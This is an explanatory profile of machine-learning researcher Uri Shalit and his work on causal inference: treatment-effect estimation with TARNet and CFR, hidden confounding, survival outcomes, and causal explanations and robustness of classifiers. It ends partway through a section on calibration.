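# Uri Shalit: career and research in causal machine learning

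## Who is Uri Shalit, and what problem does he work on?

Uri Shalit is an Israeli machine-learning researcher who develops methods for estimating, from recorded data, how a treatment would affect a particular kind of patient. His home page lists him as an associate professor in the statistics department of Tel Aviv University's School of Mathematical Sciences and a visiting research scientist at Google. Much of his research is in causal inference, the study of what an action changes rather than which things tend to occur together, and he usually applies it to medicine. Hospitals keep long records of who received which drug and what happened afterwards, but these records are easy to misread because doctors did not choose those drugs at random.

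### Education and career

Shalit earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, with a minor in history, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2006. He then did a doctorate there in neural computation under Gal Chechik and Daphna Weinshall, and held a Google Europe Fellowship in Machine Learning from 2011 to 2014. His official Tel Aviv University profile, *Prof. Uri Shalit*, dates the doctorate to 2014, while his dblp bibliography entry, *Uri Shalit*, dates the thesis, *Scalable streaming learning of dyadic relationships*, to 2015.

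"Dyadic" means "between pairs", and much of the doctoral work is about scoring how well two things match. In *Large Scale Online Learning of Image Similarity Through Ranking*, Chechik, Sharma and colleagues (2010) represented each image as a list of 10,000 numbers, nearly all zero, and scored a pair of images p and q by the product pᵀWq, where W is a table of learned weights. Their algorithm draws three images at a time: a starting image, one that shares a search query with it, and one that does not. If the matching pair does not outscore the other by a set margin, the algorithm makes the smallest change to W that restores the margin, up to a cap. It processed more than two million images within three days on a single processor, and human raters judged 35% of the ten nearest neighbours it found for a test image to be relevant. But a full table for 10,000 features holds 100 million weights.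 In *Online Learning in the Embedded Manifold of Low-rank Matrices*, Shalit, Weinshall and Chechik (2012) reduced the number of stored weights by restricting W to low-rank matrices, which are products of two much thinner tables. An ordinary training step takes W out of that set, and computing the nearest low-rank matrix is slow, so they derived a faster way to return W to the set. On text documents, the method improved retrieval precision by 33% over a full table that used about the same memory on a pre-selected set of features.

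He also spent part of the doctorate on pop music. In *Modeling Musical Influence with Topic Models*, Shalit, Weinshall and Chechik (2013) analysed the audio of 24,941 songs from 1922 to 2010 and counted a song as influential if later songs in related genres came to sound more like it. The scores correlated weakly with the influence links that allmusic.com's editors had drawn up by hand, with an average rank correlation of 0.15, against 0.07 for a simpler method. Over the whole period influence had no steady relation to innovation, although the most influential songs were more innovative than usual in the early 1970s and the mid-1990s. Three songs from 1992 by the Jamaican artist Barrington Levy were misdated 1922 in the data, and they scored as extremely influential in every version of the model until the team found the error. The score measured resemblance to later music. It could not show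 how later music would have sounded if a song had never come out, and Shalit turned next to questions of that form.

Shalit turned to causal inference as a postdoctoral researcher in David Sontag's Clinical Machine Learning Lab, first at New York University and then at MIT. The lab works on health care, where most of the data are records of treatments that doctors chose. His first paper with Sontag, *Deep Kalman Filters* (2015), was on models of systems that change over time. The word "counterfactual" first appears in his titles in 2016, in a paper with Sontag and Fredrik Johansson. In 2017 he published two papers on estimating the effects of treatments.

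The Technion in Haifa appointed Shalit senior lecturer, the equivalent of assistant professor, in 2017. According to Technion's *Teaching*, he taught an introduction to causal inference there from that winter, and in 2019 a graduate course on machine learning in health care, where he and the physician Danny Eytan moderated the discussions. He held the Schmidt Career Advancement Chair in Artificial Intelligence in 2023–2024. Tel Aviv University dates both his promotion to associate professor at the Technion and his appointment in Tel Aviv to 2024. Unlike his causal and medical papers from this period, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which he wrote with nineteen co-authors, presents a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for language models.

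### The problem: what would have happened otherwise

To see the difficulty, suppose a hospital has 200 patients with the same disease and has given a drug to 100 of them. Doctors tend to give the drug to the sickest patients, so 80 of the treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20 of the untreated.

| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | +10 points |
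| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | +10 points |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) | −14 points |

The drug helps both severe and mild patients, but the bottom row alone makes it look harmful. Severity is a confounder, a factor that affects both which treatment patients get and how they fare.

Without the drug, the 100 treated patients would have recovered at the untreated rates for their severity: 40% of the 80 severe cases and 80% of the 20 mild ones, or 48 recoveries. With the drug, 58 recovered, so the drug led to 10 more recoveries. The untreated group had 72 recoveries, 24 more than the treated patients would have had without the drug, because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. Comparing the two groups directly is therefore off by 24 points, which outweighs the drug's benefit. In a randomised trial, patients would be assigned to treatment at random, and severity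 would tend to even out between the two groups. Shalit works mostly with observational data, which are records of treatments chosen in ordinary practice.

The figure of 48 is a counterfactual: it describes what would have happened had one thing been different. Statisticians write such quantities as potential outcomes. Each patient has two, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. If a patient took the drug, we can observe Y(1) but never Y(0). *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (Parnas, Even and colleagues, 2026), which Shalit co-wrote, calls this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. The problem remains in randomised trials, as the paper points out, because nobody can be in both arms.

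So researchers settle for an average over similar people. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average difference a treatment makes among people with the same recorded features x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In the invented hospital, severity is the only feature, and the CATE is 10 percentage points for both severe and mild patients. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag called the CATE the "individual treatment effect" in their 2017 paper. That term can be misleading, and in the 2026 paper it refers only to the comparison within a single person.

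Among the severe patients, recovery rates of 50% with the drug and 40% without it could mean that the drug rescues one patient in ten and harms nobody. They could also mean that it rescues half of the patients and prevents recovery in another 40% who would have recovered without it. Both drugs have the same CATE, and no amount of data on recovery rates can distinguish them. Parnas and colleagues also warn about averages themselves. They imagine a policy that costs many low-paid people a little each month and brings a few high earners a great deal. Judged by a perfectly estimated CATE, the policy would look beneficial, though most people would lose money.

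Even the average is available only on conditions. Strong ignorability is the assumption that the data record all confounders and that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. In the notation of the 2026 paper, with T for the treatment a patient received, it has two parts:

- Unconfoundedness: {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ T | X. Among patients with the same features, who got the drug is unrelated to how they would have fared with it or without it.
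- Positivity: η ≤ P(T = 1 | X = x) ≤ 1 − η for some η above zero. The chance of treatment never reaches 0 or 1. In the invented hospital it is 80% for severe patients and 20% for mild ones.

A further assumption ties the notation to the records: the outcome on file is the potential outcome for the treatment the patient actually had. From there the argument is short. Unconfoundedness means that treated severe patients are a fair sample of all severe patients as far as Y(1) goes, so their 50% recovery rate can stand for the whole severe group. The same holds for the untreated and their 40%. Positivity guarantees that there are patients of both sorts to look at. The CATE then equals a difference between two averages of recorded outcomes:

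τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, T = 1] − E[Y | X = x, T = 0]

Each part can fail. If the hospital had treated every severe patient, its records would not show how such patients do without the drug, and any figure for them would be a guess from the mild cases. If it had never recorded severity, an analyst would have only the bottom row of the table. This second failure, called hidden confounding, is more dangerous because the remaining data would not reveal it. A drug that really did lower recovery by 14 points could produce the same records. Collecting data on ten times as many patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

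With one feature and two groups, the calculation is a subtraction. But real records hold so many features per patient that hardly any two patients match on all of them, so there are no matching groups to compare. Instead, a machine learning model has to predict both outcomes for each kind of patient from others who are similar but not identical.

### Research programme and collaborators

Shalit divides his research into three threads. First, he applies machine learning and causal inference to health care, using large collections of health data to build decision-support tools. Second, he develops methods and theory that combine the two fields, especially for effects that differ between individuals and for learning policies, which are rules that map a patient's features to a treatment. Third, he applies causal ideas to core machine learning, including robust learning, domain adaptation (training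 on one source of data for use on another) and cooperation between people and AI. His research has widened over time. An older Technion page lists only the first two threads, but by 2021 his biography for ML4H, a meeting on machine learning for health, also included robust learning, transfer learning and interpretability.

Shalit calls the relation between causal inference and machine learning a two-way street, a phrase that appears as the subtitle of a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In *Causal Inference and Machine Learning*, he describes how learning theory guides the design of algorithms that infer individual-level effects, and how causal ideas help to train robust classifiers and interpret image-recognition systems. For example, a program trained at the invented hospital to predict recovery, without data on severity, would learn that patients on the drug do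 worse. Its predictions would be accurate there but wrong at a hospital that gave the drug mainly to mild cases. Machine-learning researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation. One of Shalit's projects at the Technion aimed to train a model on one hospital's data that would also work at hospitals it had not been trained on.

His co-authors divide roughly along the same lines. He did the founding work on treatment effects with Sontag and Johansson. Clinical Machine Learning Lab's *Meet the Team* lists Johansson, now at Chalmers University of Technology, and Shalit among the lab's former postdocs. Between 2020 and 2022, he wrote several papers with Andrew Jesson and Yarin Gal on how uncertain an estimated effect is, including when confounders are missing. He worked with Nathan Kallus on hidden confounding, first on using experiments to remove it (2018) and later on bounding its possible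 effect on an estimate (2023). He studied the same problem with Guy Tennenholtz and Shie Mannor in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions and the recorded decisions may rest on facts missing from the data. Malka Gorfine is a co-author on a study of Covid-19 patients and on work about outcomes measured as the time until an event, the subject of a 2025 paper listed in ML Anthology's *Shalit, Uri*.

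Shalit mentored Amir Feder and Yoav Wald, his main collaborators on explaining language models and on classifiers that generalize across domains. His medical work depends on two physicians at Rambam Medical Center in Haifa: Eytan, who directs the pediatric critical care unit, and Oren Caspi, who directs the heart failure unit.

Shalit's public remarks are mostly about this research. In an interview on a Hebrew-language podcast, in the same feed as Podbean's *What do Data Scientists do in the Army*, he discussed health care, causal inference and the music study. In March 2022 the Technion and Rambam held the opening conference of a joint centre for AI in health care. In a statement published in American Friends of Rambam's *Technion-Rambam Hack* (2022), Shalit welcomed it as a link between doctors and engineers and "a significant means of influencing human well-being". He said that data scientists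 need above all a huge amount of data, and that the clinical world needs experts who can analyse it. A few searches of English and Hebrew sources, including news, found no public statement by him on AI risk, alignment, governance or language models.

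## How does he estimate what a treatment does for a particular patient?

Shalit's best-known method is a neural network that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Training penalises the network if its internal representation of the treated patients differs too much from that of the untreated ones. He developed it with Johansson and Sontag on the assumption that the data include every confounder. Much of his later work is about what to do when they don't.

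### Predicting for patients whose treatment is reversed

To estimate a treatment's effect from hospital records, a model has to predict how the same patients would have fared if every doctor had made the opposite choice.

In *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016), Johansson, Shalit and Sontag recognised this as covariate shift, a standard machine learning problem in which a model is used on a different mix of inputs from the one it was trained on. The recorded pairs of patient x and treatment t follow the distribution P(x)·P(t | x), and the missing pairs follow P(x)·P(1 − t | x). In a trial that assigns treatment by a fair coin, the two distributions are the same. In a hospital that almost never gives a certain drug to men, they differ greatly, and any prediction of how men would respond to the drug is based on a handful of cases.

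To address this, they trained a network to turn each patient's data into a list of numbers, called a representation, in which treated and untreated patients look alike. Training balances accurate prediction of the recorded outcomes against similarity between the two groups' representations. They tested the method on simulated data, where the outcomes with and without treatment are both known. In one simulation, a reader's opinion of 5,000 news items depended on whether the reader saw them on a phone or a desktop computer. The typical error in the estimated effect was 2.0 for the balanced network and 3.8 for an ordinary one.

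In this design, the network received the treatment as one extra number beside a representation that could be hundreds of numbers long, so the treatment's influence could get lost. One version had only a linear layer after that point, so it could only estimate the same treatment effect for everyone. It did little better than plain linear regression at distinguishing individual effects.

### TARNet, CFR and the error bound

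The three authors fixed this in *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2017). Their network first computes a representation Φ(x) and then splits into two "heads", h₁ for the outcome with treatment and h₀ for the outcome without it. Each patient's record updates the shared layers and only the head for the treatment that patient received. The estimated effect is the difference between the heads:

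τ̂(x) = h₁(Φ(x)) − h₀(Φ(x))

This is TARNet, the treatment-agnostic representation network. Counterfactual regression, or CFR, is the same network with a balancing penalty. It minimises

prediction error + λ · (model complexity) + α · IPM(treated, untreated)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and α = 0 gives TARNet. IPM stands for integral probability metric, a family of distances between two groups. To compute one, take a family of functions and find the function whose average differs most between the groups. The Wasserstein distance, one of the two that the authors used, allows any function that changes no faster than its input. In the invented hospital of the previous section, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones are severe cases. With severe coded as 1 and mild as 0, the Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.6.

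To score an estimate, the authors used a measure from the statistician Jennifer Hill called PEHE, for precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect. Despite the name it measures error, so lower is better:

ε_PEHE = ∫ (τ̂(x) − τ(x))² p(x) dx

This is the squared error in the CATE, averaged over the population. Nobody can compute it from real records, because nobody observes τ(x). The paper's main theorem bounds it by quantities that are mostly measurable:

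ε_PEHE ≤ 2 · (ε₀ + ε₁ + B · IPM(treated, untreated) − 2σ²)

Here ε₀ and ε₁ are the expected squared errors of the two heads, each measured on the patients who received the corresponding treatment. The distance term measures how far apart the two groups are in the representation Φ, B is a constant that depends on Φ and the heads, and σ² is outcome noise that no model could predict. So effect estimates are accurate if the network predicts recorded outcomes well and its representation does not separate the treated from the untreated.

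The proof first bounds the error in the estimated effect. An effect is the difference between two outcomes, so its squared error is at most twice the sum of the squared errors on those outcomes. Half of these errors concern outcomes that nobody recorded, such as the error of h₁ on untreated patients. The second step bounds these using the errors on recorded outcomes. The expected error of h₁ depends on the kind of patient, so its average over the untreated can differ from its average over the treated only as far as the two groups differ. The IPM term caps the gap between these averages. In a randomised trial the IPM term is zero, and the task reduces to fitting two ordinary prediction models.

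The second step needs strong ignorability. If treated and untreated patients with the same features would respond differently, the error of h₁ on one group can't be used to infer its error on the other. The step also needs an invertible representation, so that the original features can be recovered. If Φ gave severe and mild patients the same number, the distance would fall from 0.6 to zero, but the heads would learn only the overall recovery rates, 58% and 72%, which make the drug look harmful. An invertible Φ keeps severity available to the heads. It can still reduce the distance by shrinking a feature's scale, but B tends to grow when it does, so shrinking every feature does not generally lower the bound.

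The theorem is better treated as a guide to what to minimise than as a guarantee for a particular model. B cannot be calculated for most distances, so the authors folded it into α and left open how to choose α. The training objective also doesn't force the network to be invertible.

### Tests on infants and job seekers

The first test used the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised experiment on home visits by specialists to premature babies. Hill had turned it into a benchmark by removing the treated children of non-white mothers, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children with 25 recorded features. She then simulated the outcomes, so the true effects are known. Shalit and his co-authors averaged their results over 1,000 simulations, each with an average effect of 4 on the treated children.

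The second test, Jobs, used real outcomes from a job-training programme. It combined a randomised trial of 297 trainees and 425 controls with 2,490 untrained people from a separate survey. The true effect on each person is unknown, so the authors scored "policy risk", roughly the unemployment rate that would follow if only people with a positive estimated effect got training. They could measure it only on the trial participants. The table gives results for people whose data was not used to fit the models.

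| Method | IHDP: root of PEHE | Jobs: policy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate linear or logistic models | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| BART (a sum of small decision trees) | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| Causal forest (an average of many trees) | 3.8 | 0.20 |
| Balanced network from 2016 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| TARNet | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| CFR with Wasserstein distance | 0.76 | 0.21 |

On IHDP, most of the gain comes from the two-headed design and a smaller part from the balancing penalty. On Jobs, the penalty did not improve policy risk, and causal forest did about as well as either network. Shalit and colleagues suggested that the penalty did not help because they had to score the methods on a randomised subset, where there was no imbalance to correct.

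### Can balancing throw away a confounder?

Features that separate treated from untreated patients, such as severity, are often the ones that matter most, and a strong penalty pushes the network to ignore them. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, including Nathan Kallus, addressed this in a longer paper, *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020), which appeared in a journal in 2022. They argued that balancing should remove only features that predict the treatment and not the outcome, such as a doctor's habit of prescribing one brand, because dropping those loses nothing. But data alone cannot confirm that a given representation has kept every confounder. In their IHDP experiments, accuracy improved until α reached about 1 and worsened above 2.

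Their main addition was to let the method also reweight patients. In the invented hospital, one can count each treated severe patient as 0.625 of a person and each treated mild patient as 2.5. The treated group then has the same half-and-half mix as the whole hospital, and its recovery rate becomes 70%. The same procedure gives 60% for the untreated, so the difference is the correct 10 points, and no information about severity is lost. However, 20 mild patients now account for half the treated group's total weight, so chance affects the estimate more.

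The extended method learns the weights and the representation together. The authors proved that, as the data grow, its error approaches the lowest its class of models can achieve, provided the groups overlap sufficiently and the data record all confounders. This answers the objection in theory, at least where the groups overlap. In their experiments, learned weights also made the results less sensitive to an excessive penalty. With limited data, researchers still have to choose α without seeing the true effects. For IHDP, the authors approximated those effects by comparing each patient with the most similar one who had the other treatment.

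### Was IHDP a fair test?

After the 2016 and 2017 papers, IHDP became the standard benchmark for this kind of method. In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) traced much of TARNet's large lead over causal forest on IHDP to how Hill had simulated the outcomes. The untreated outcome is an exponential function of a weighted sum of features, and the treated outcome is a linear function of nearly the same sum. A network with shared layers is well suited to this structure. A forest averages over similar patients and does badly where the exponential is steepest.

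Averaging the error across 100 simulations made the gap look larger, because the spread of true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 and a few extreme simulations dominated the average. In the simulations with little spread, forests did better than networks. When the critics changed the simulation so that the treatment added a simple linear effect to the untreated outcome, the ranking nearly reversed, and causal forest did best throughout.

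Other benchmarks have biases too. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021), an earlier version of the critique, examined part of a 2016 competition whose results Shalit had helped to write up. The forests won there, but the organisers had converted 27 count variables into yes-or-no variables before simulating outcomes, which suits decision trees. The networks improved substantially when given the converted data.

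This criticism makes TARNet's lead on IHDP weak evidence that it would lead on hospital data. Johansson and colleagues had already conceded in 2020 that IHDP is "but a single sample" of the problems a method may be applied to, and called for a more varied set of benchmarks. The criticism does not affect the error bound, and the critics did not test the balancing penalty, which they left out to keep the comparison simple.

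### When a confounder is missing

If the invented hospital had not recorded severity, its data would show only the overall recovery rates, 58% with the drug and 72% without it. If none of the untreated patients would have recovered with the drug, and all of the treated patients would have recovered without it, the drug lowers the recovery rate by 57 points. At the opposite extreme, it raises the rate by 43 points. The true effect of +10 lies in this range, but so do zero and the raw difference of −14. More data of the same kind would not narrow the range, so a narrower answer requires an assumption. Shalit has worked on three kinds of assumption.

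Records often contain **proxies** for variables they omit. Suppose the hospital kept a triage flag that matches true severity 80% of the time, regardless of treatment or outcome. Comparing only patients with the same flag gives an effect of about −8 points, which is closer to the truth than −14 but still has the wrong sign. Someone who knew the 80% figure could use algebra to correct for the flag's errors and recover the true effect of +10 points.

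Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, tried to do this without knowing how the proxies relate to the confounder or what kind of variable the confounder is. Their method, CEVAE, trains one network to estimate the hidden confounder from a patient's record and another to reproduce the features, treatment and outcome from that estimate. For a new patient, it draws many plausible values of the confounder, predicts the outcome with and without treatment for each, and averages over the draws.

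CEVAE assumes that the recorded data suffice to reconstruct, at least approximately, how the hidden variable relates to everything else. If they do, a short proof shows that the treatment's effect can be calculated. Shalit and his co-authors admitted that there is little theory on when such training finds the true model. They reported that CEVAE was more robust than other methods to noise added to known confounders. Rissanen and Marttinen tested it more widely in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) and found that it worked in some simple cases but gave wrong effects when the hidden variable was misspecified or the data were complex. This is a serious problem because CEVAE is meant for confounders of unknown form, so a user would have no way to notice the failure.

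*Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) used a small randomised trial to correct estimates from a larger set of records. The method first estimates effects from the records as if they included every relevant factor. It then models the gap between the trial's results and these estimates as a simple function of patient features, and adds the modelled gap to the estimates. In the invented hospital, the records give −14 and a trial would give about +10, so the correction is about +24.

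The method is most useful when the trial covers only some patients, say those aged 40 to 60, and the records cover everyone. It then has to extend the correction to 80-year-olds. This works if the bias follows the assumed form, for example a straight line in age, beyond the trial's range. The trial data can't test this assumption, but it is weaker than assuming there is no hidden confounding.

**A limit on the confounding.** Without proxies or a trial, an analyst can still ask how strong hidden confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. A common approach is to assume that hidden factors change a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ in either direction, relative to the overall odds among patients whose records look the same. In the invented hospital, the overall odds are even, but severe patients have odds of 4 to 1 and mild patients 1 to 4, so the true Λ is 4.

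| Assumed limit Λ | Possible effect of the drug, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | −14 |
| 1.5 | −28 to 0 |
| 4 | −46 to +29 |

We can therefore conclude that the drug does harm only if hidden factors shift the odds by less than a factor of 1.5. A doctor who knows that the sickest patients usually get the drug would not accept that limit or the conclusion that depends on it.

Jesson, Mindermann, Shalit and colleagues built such ranges for individual patients in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021). Their ranges also widen for patients unlike those in the data. In *B-Learner* (2023), Oprescu, Shalit and colleagues presented a procedure that works with forests, neural networks or other prediction methods. They proved that, under suitable conditions, its ranges converge to the narrowest ones the assumption allows.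 Neither method can determine Λ from the records, so users have to choose it based on what they know about how doctors choose treatments. A realistic value may leave a range too wide to act on.

### Survival times

Many medical outcomes are times, such as months until death, and studies often end before the event happens. A patient last known to be alive at 30 months survived at least that long, but the exact survival time is unknown. Statisticians call such a record censored. Dropping these patients would bias the estimate towards people who died early.

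Meir, Shalit and Gorfine (2025) addressed this in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effect in Time-to-Event Outcomes* with a method called MISTR. It uses survival trees, which group patients with similar prospects, to fill in plausible event times for the censored patients. It does this several times and combines the resulting effect estimates, so the final uncertainty accounts for not knowing the true times. An earlier method, causal survival forest, gives extra weight to patients whose times are known, which becomes unstable when there are few of them. In simulations with heavy censoring, MISTR was more accurate than causal survival forest.

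MISTR can also handle hidden confounding if the data contain an instrument, a variable that influences which treatment people get and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The usual example is a random offer of treatment that some people decline. The paper applies MISTR to an HIV drug trial and to an unemployment experiment in Illinois. The evidence that MISTR is more accurate comes from the simulations, where the true effects are known.

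## How has he used causal ideas to explain models and make them robust?

Since 2019, Shalit has worked on explaining classifiers and on training classifiers that still work in a new hospital or country. Both lines of work deal with spurious correlations. To explain a classifier, he compares its output on an input with its output on an altered copy of that input. Researchers can't make the same comparison for a patient, who either takes a drug or doesn't. Anyone with access to a classifier can run it on both versions, and the hard part is making the altered copy.

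### The causal concept effect

If most photographs of bicycles in a collection also show cars, a classifier's score for "bicycle" will tend to be higher on photographs with cars, even if the cars don't affect the score. An explanation method based on correlations with the score will wrongly attribute the higher scores to the cars, although editing the cars out would leave the score unchanged.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this editing test into a definition. For a concept C that an image I can contain or lack, the causal concept effect on a classifier f is

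CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The expression do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image and changing nothing else. The formula is an average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. Without the "do", it would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, which is the same mistake as comparing treated and untreated patients directly.

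Shalit and his colleagues tested the definition on images of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. They could recolour any bar, so they knew the true effect of colour. The table compares that effect with the difference measured without intervention and with TCAV, an established method that measures how sensitive the network's output is to an internal direction associated with the concept.

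| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, colour had no influence, but both of the other measures showed some. In the last row, its influence was only a little more than half of what they showed.

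Photographs are harder to edit than bars, so the authors trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from random numbers, a class label and a setting for the concept. Flipping only the concept setting produces a pair of images to compare. On the bars in the last row, this method gave an estimated effect of 0.59, and the true effect was 0.58. On photographs of bathrooms and showers, with an object pasted into nearly all the bathrooms, the estimate was 0.65 and the true effect was 0.69. A variant that starts from a real image can explain a single prediction, but its estimates were only about half the true effect in both cases.

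The generator learns from the same correlated data as the classifier, so it may add a car when asked for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggested testing the generator with a dummy concept that cannot have any effect, and they measured an effect of 0.003 for theirs. A generator is probably unreliable if it fails this check, but it may still mix up real concepts if it passes.

### CausaLM: changing the representation and not the text

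Text posed a bigger problem. Suppose a classifier judges whether news articles are positive or negative, and we want to know whether it relies on the adjectives or on which politician the article is about. Replacing the politician would also change the topics, the other people named and probably the adjectives, and the language generators of 2020 could not reliably rewrite an article with only one thing changed. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, left the text alone and changed the representation that the language model BERT computes from it. Their method has four steps:

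1. Choose a treated concept, whose effect is in question (here the adjectives), and a control concept that is entangled with it and has to survive (the politician).
2. Train BERT further on its original tasks, which are filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Add one output that predicts the control concept and another that predicts the treated concept. Adjust BERT so that the control concept becomes easy to predict and the treated concept hard.
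3. Train the classifier once on the original representation and once on the altered one.
4. Run both classifiers on the same test texts, add up the absolute differences between their class probabilities, and average over the texts.

The second step minimises

hidden-word error + next-sentence error + control-concept error − λ · treated-concept error

where λ sets how hard the training pushes the treated concept out. If the probabilities for three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the difference in the fourth step is 0.6. The approach resembles the balanced representations in Shalit's work on treatment effects, but the control concept adds a safeguard against discarding a confounder.

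Checking the estimates required texts with known counterfactuals. For product and film reviews, the researchers used a program to delete every adjective. For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences about people's moods from 42 templates and swapped the names and pronouns. They also varied how strongly each concept correlated with the label in the data. The table shows the weakest and strongest settings. INLP is an earlier method that erases a concept without protecting any others.

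| Concept and correlation with the label | True effect | CausaLM | Difference without intervention | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, weak | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | not tested |
| Adjectives, strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |
| Gender, weak | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, weak | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

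CausaLM was never off by more than 0.04, and it was much closer than the alternatives in most rows. But an error of that size matters when the true effect is small. For race in the weak setting, the estimate was three times the true effect. This is probably partly because the method compares two separately trained classifiers, which will disagree a little whatever the concept, and absolute differences cannot cancel out. The method is therefore better at finding large effects than at showing that a small one exists.

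The altered representation also made classifiers more robust. For classifiers trained on data with the strong correlation and tested on data with the weak one, removing the treated concept raised accuracy from 92% to 97% for both gender and race, and from 58% to 74% for the topic of a review.

### Can a concept be removed cleanly?

Feder and colleagues checked the removal by training new classifiers to recover each concept from the altered representation. These did only slightly better than chance for adjectives and gender, while race and topic were easier to recover. The removal was fairly thorough, but it also lowered accuracy on the control concepts by 2 to 10 percentage points. The researchers note that a classifier's failure to recover a concept shows only that this classifier could not use the information, which may still be there. The removal may also have erased concepts that nobody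 thought to control for.

Some concepts may be impossible to separate, even in principle. If a doctor's note recommends a treatment because the patient is depressed, no sensible version of the note removes the depression and keeps the reason for the treatment. The test for gender and race also compares two different effects. CausaLM estimates the effect of removing gender from the representation, but the true effect in the table comes from switching it between male and female. The numbers are close, but they may not be for other concepts.

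Shalit and his co-authors called for a dataset with natural text and precise counterfactuals. Two of those co-authors, Amir Feder and Roi Reichart, helped build one without him, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022). The team started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them as if the food, service, noise or ambience had been different, which produced 15,089 texts in all. An explanation method has to predict how much each edit changes a classifier's output on that particular review, which is harder than estimating an average change.

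Abraham and colleagues tested six methods, including CausaLM, and found that most could not beat the simple baseline of finding another real review with the desired combination of qualities and comparing the classifier's outputs on the two. This is a reason not to expect CausaLM's accuracy on template sentences to carry over to individual reviews written by people, although it does not show that CausaLM in particular lost to the baseline.

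### Explanations from generated text

Later researchers returned to using counterfactual texts, which CausaLM had avoided. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes how to train a second model to imitate the model being explained on both original texts and approximate counterfactuals. Language models can now write counterfactual texts, and Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues used such texts in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) to map how a model gets from a text to a prediction. Reichart is again a co-author, but Shalit is not.

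Their method prompts the model under study to classify a set of texts and name concepts that separate the classes. The model then rewrites each text many times, changing one concept at a time. For example, it might change a headache that gets worse in the light to one that began this morning, to weaken the evidence for migraine. The procedure keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. A standard algorithm for inferring causal graphs then draws arrows between the concepts and the prediction.

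Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues found that the three models they studied used similar concepts for structured synthetic texts, but each used different ones for natural texts. Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers tested whether the graphs were stable and whether the concepts pointing to a node predicted it well. These tests cannot rule out a shared error, because the same model proposes the concepts, labels the texts and writes the counterfactuals.

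One of their tasks, diagnosing synthetic patients with migraine, sinusitis or influenza, comes from *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations of large language models, also by other researchers. It derives structural counterfactuals from an explicit causal model of how each text came about, so researchers can score an explanation against a known answer, as *CausaLM* did with its templates.

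### Errors that do not depend on the input

CausaLM can remove an unreliable concept only if someone identifies it first. Shalit has also worked on training methods that do not require this. In *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019), Greenfeld and Shalit borrowed an idea from research on discovering causal graphs and trained models to make their errors statistically independent of their inputs. Suppose the label always equals the input, which is almost always 1 and very rarely 0. A model that always outputs 1 has a tiny average error but is wrong on every 0. By contrast, a model that is always 0.01 too low has errors that do not depend on the input, and adding a constant makes it exact. Greenfeld and Shalit proved that the measure of dependence they used limits how much worse a model can do when the mix of inputs changes. On microscope images of mouse cells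 from a new day and a new microscope, their method reached 95.3% accuracy, against 93.8% with ordinary training. The guarantee assumes that the mix changes smoothly and that the relation between input and label stays the same, an assumption that spurious correlations break.

### Calibration in many domains at once

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of illness are ill. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, examined what follows when a classifier is calibrated in each training domain separately. If 85% of the patients given a 90% chance are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals.

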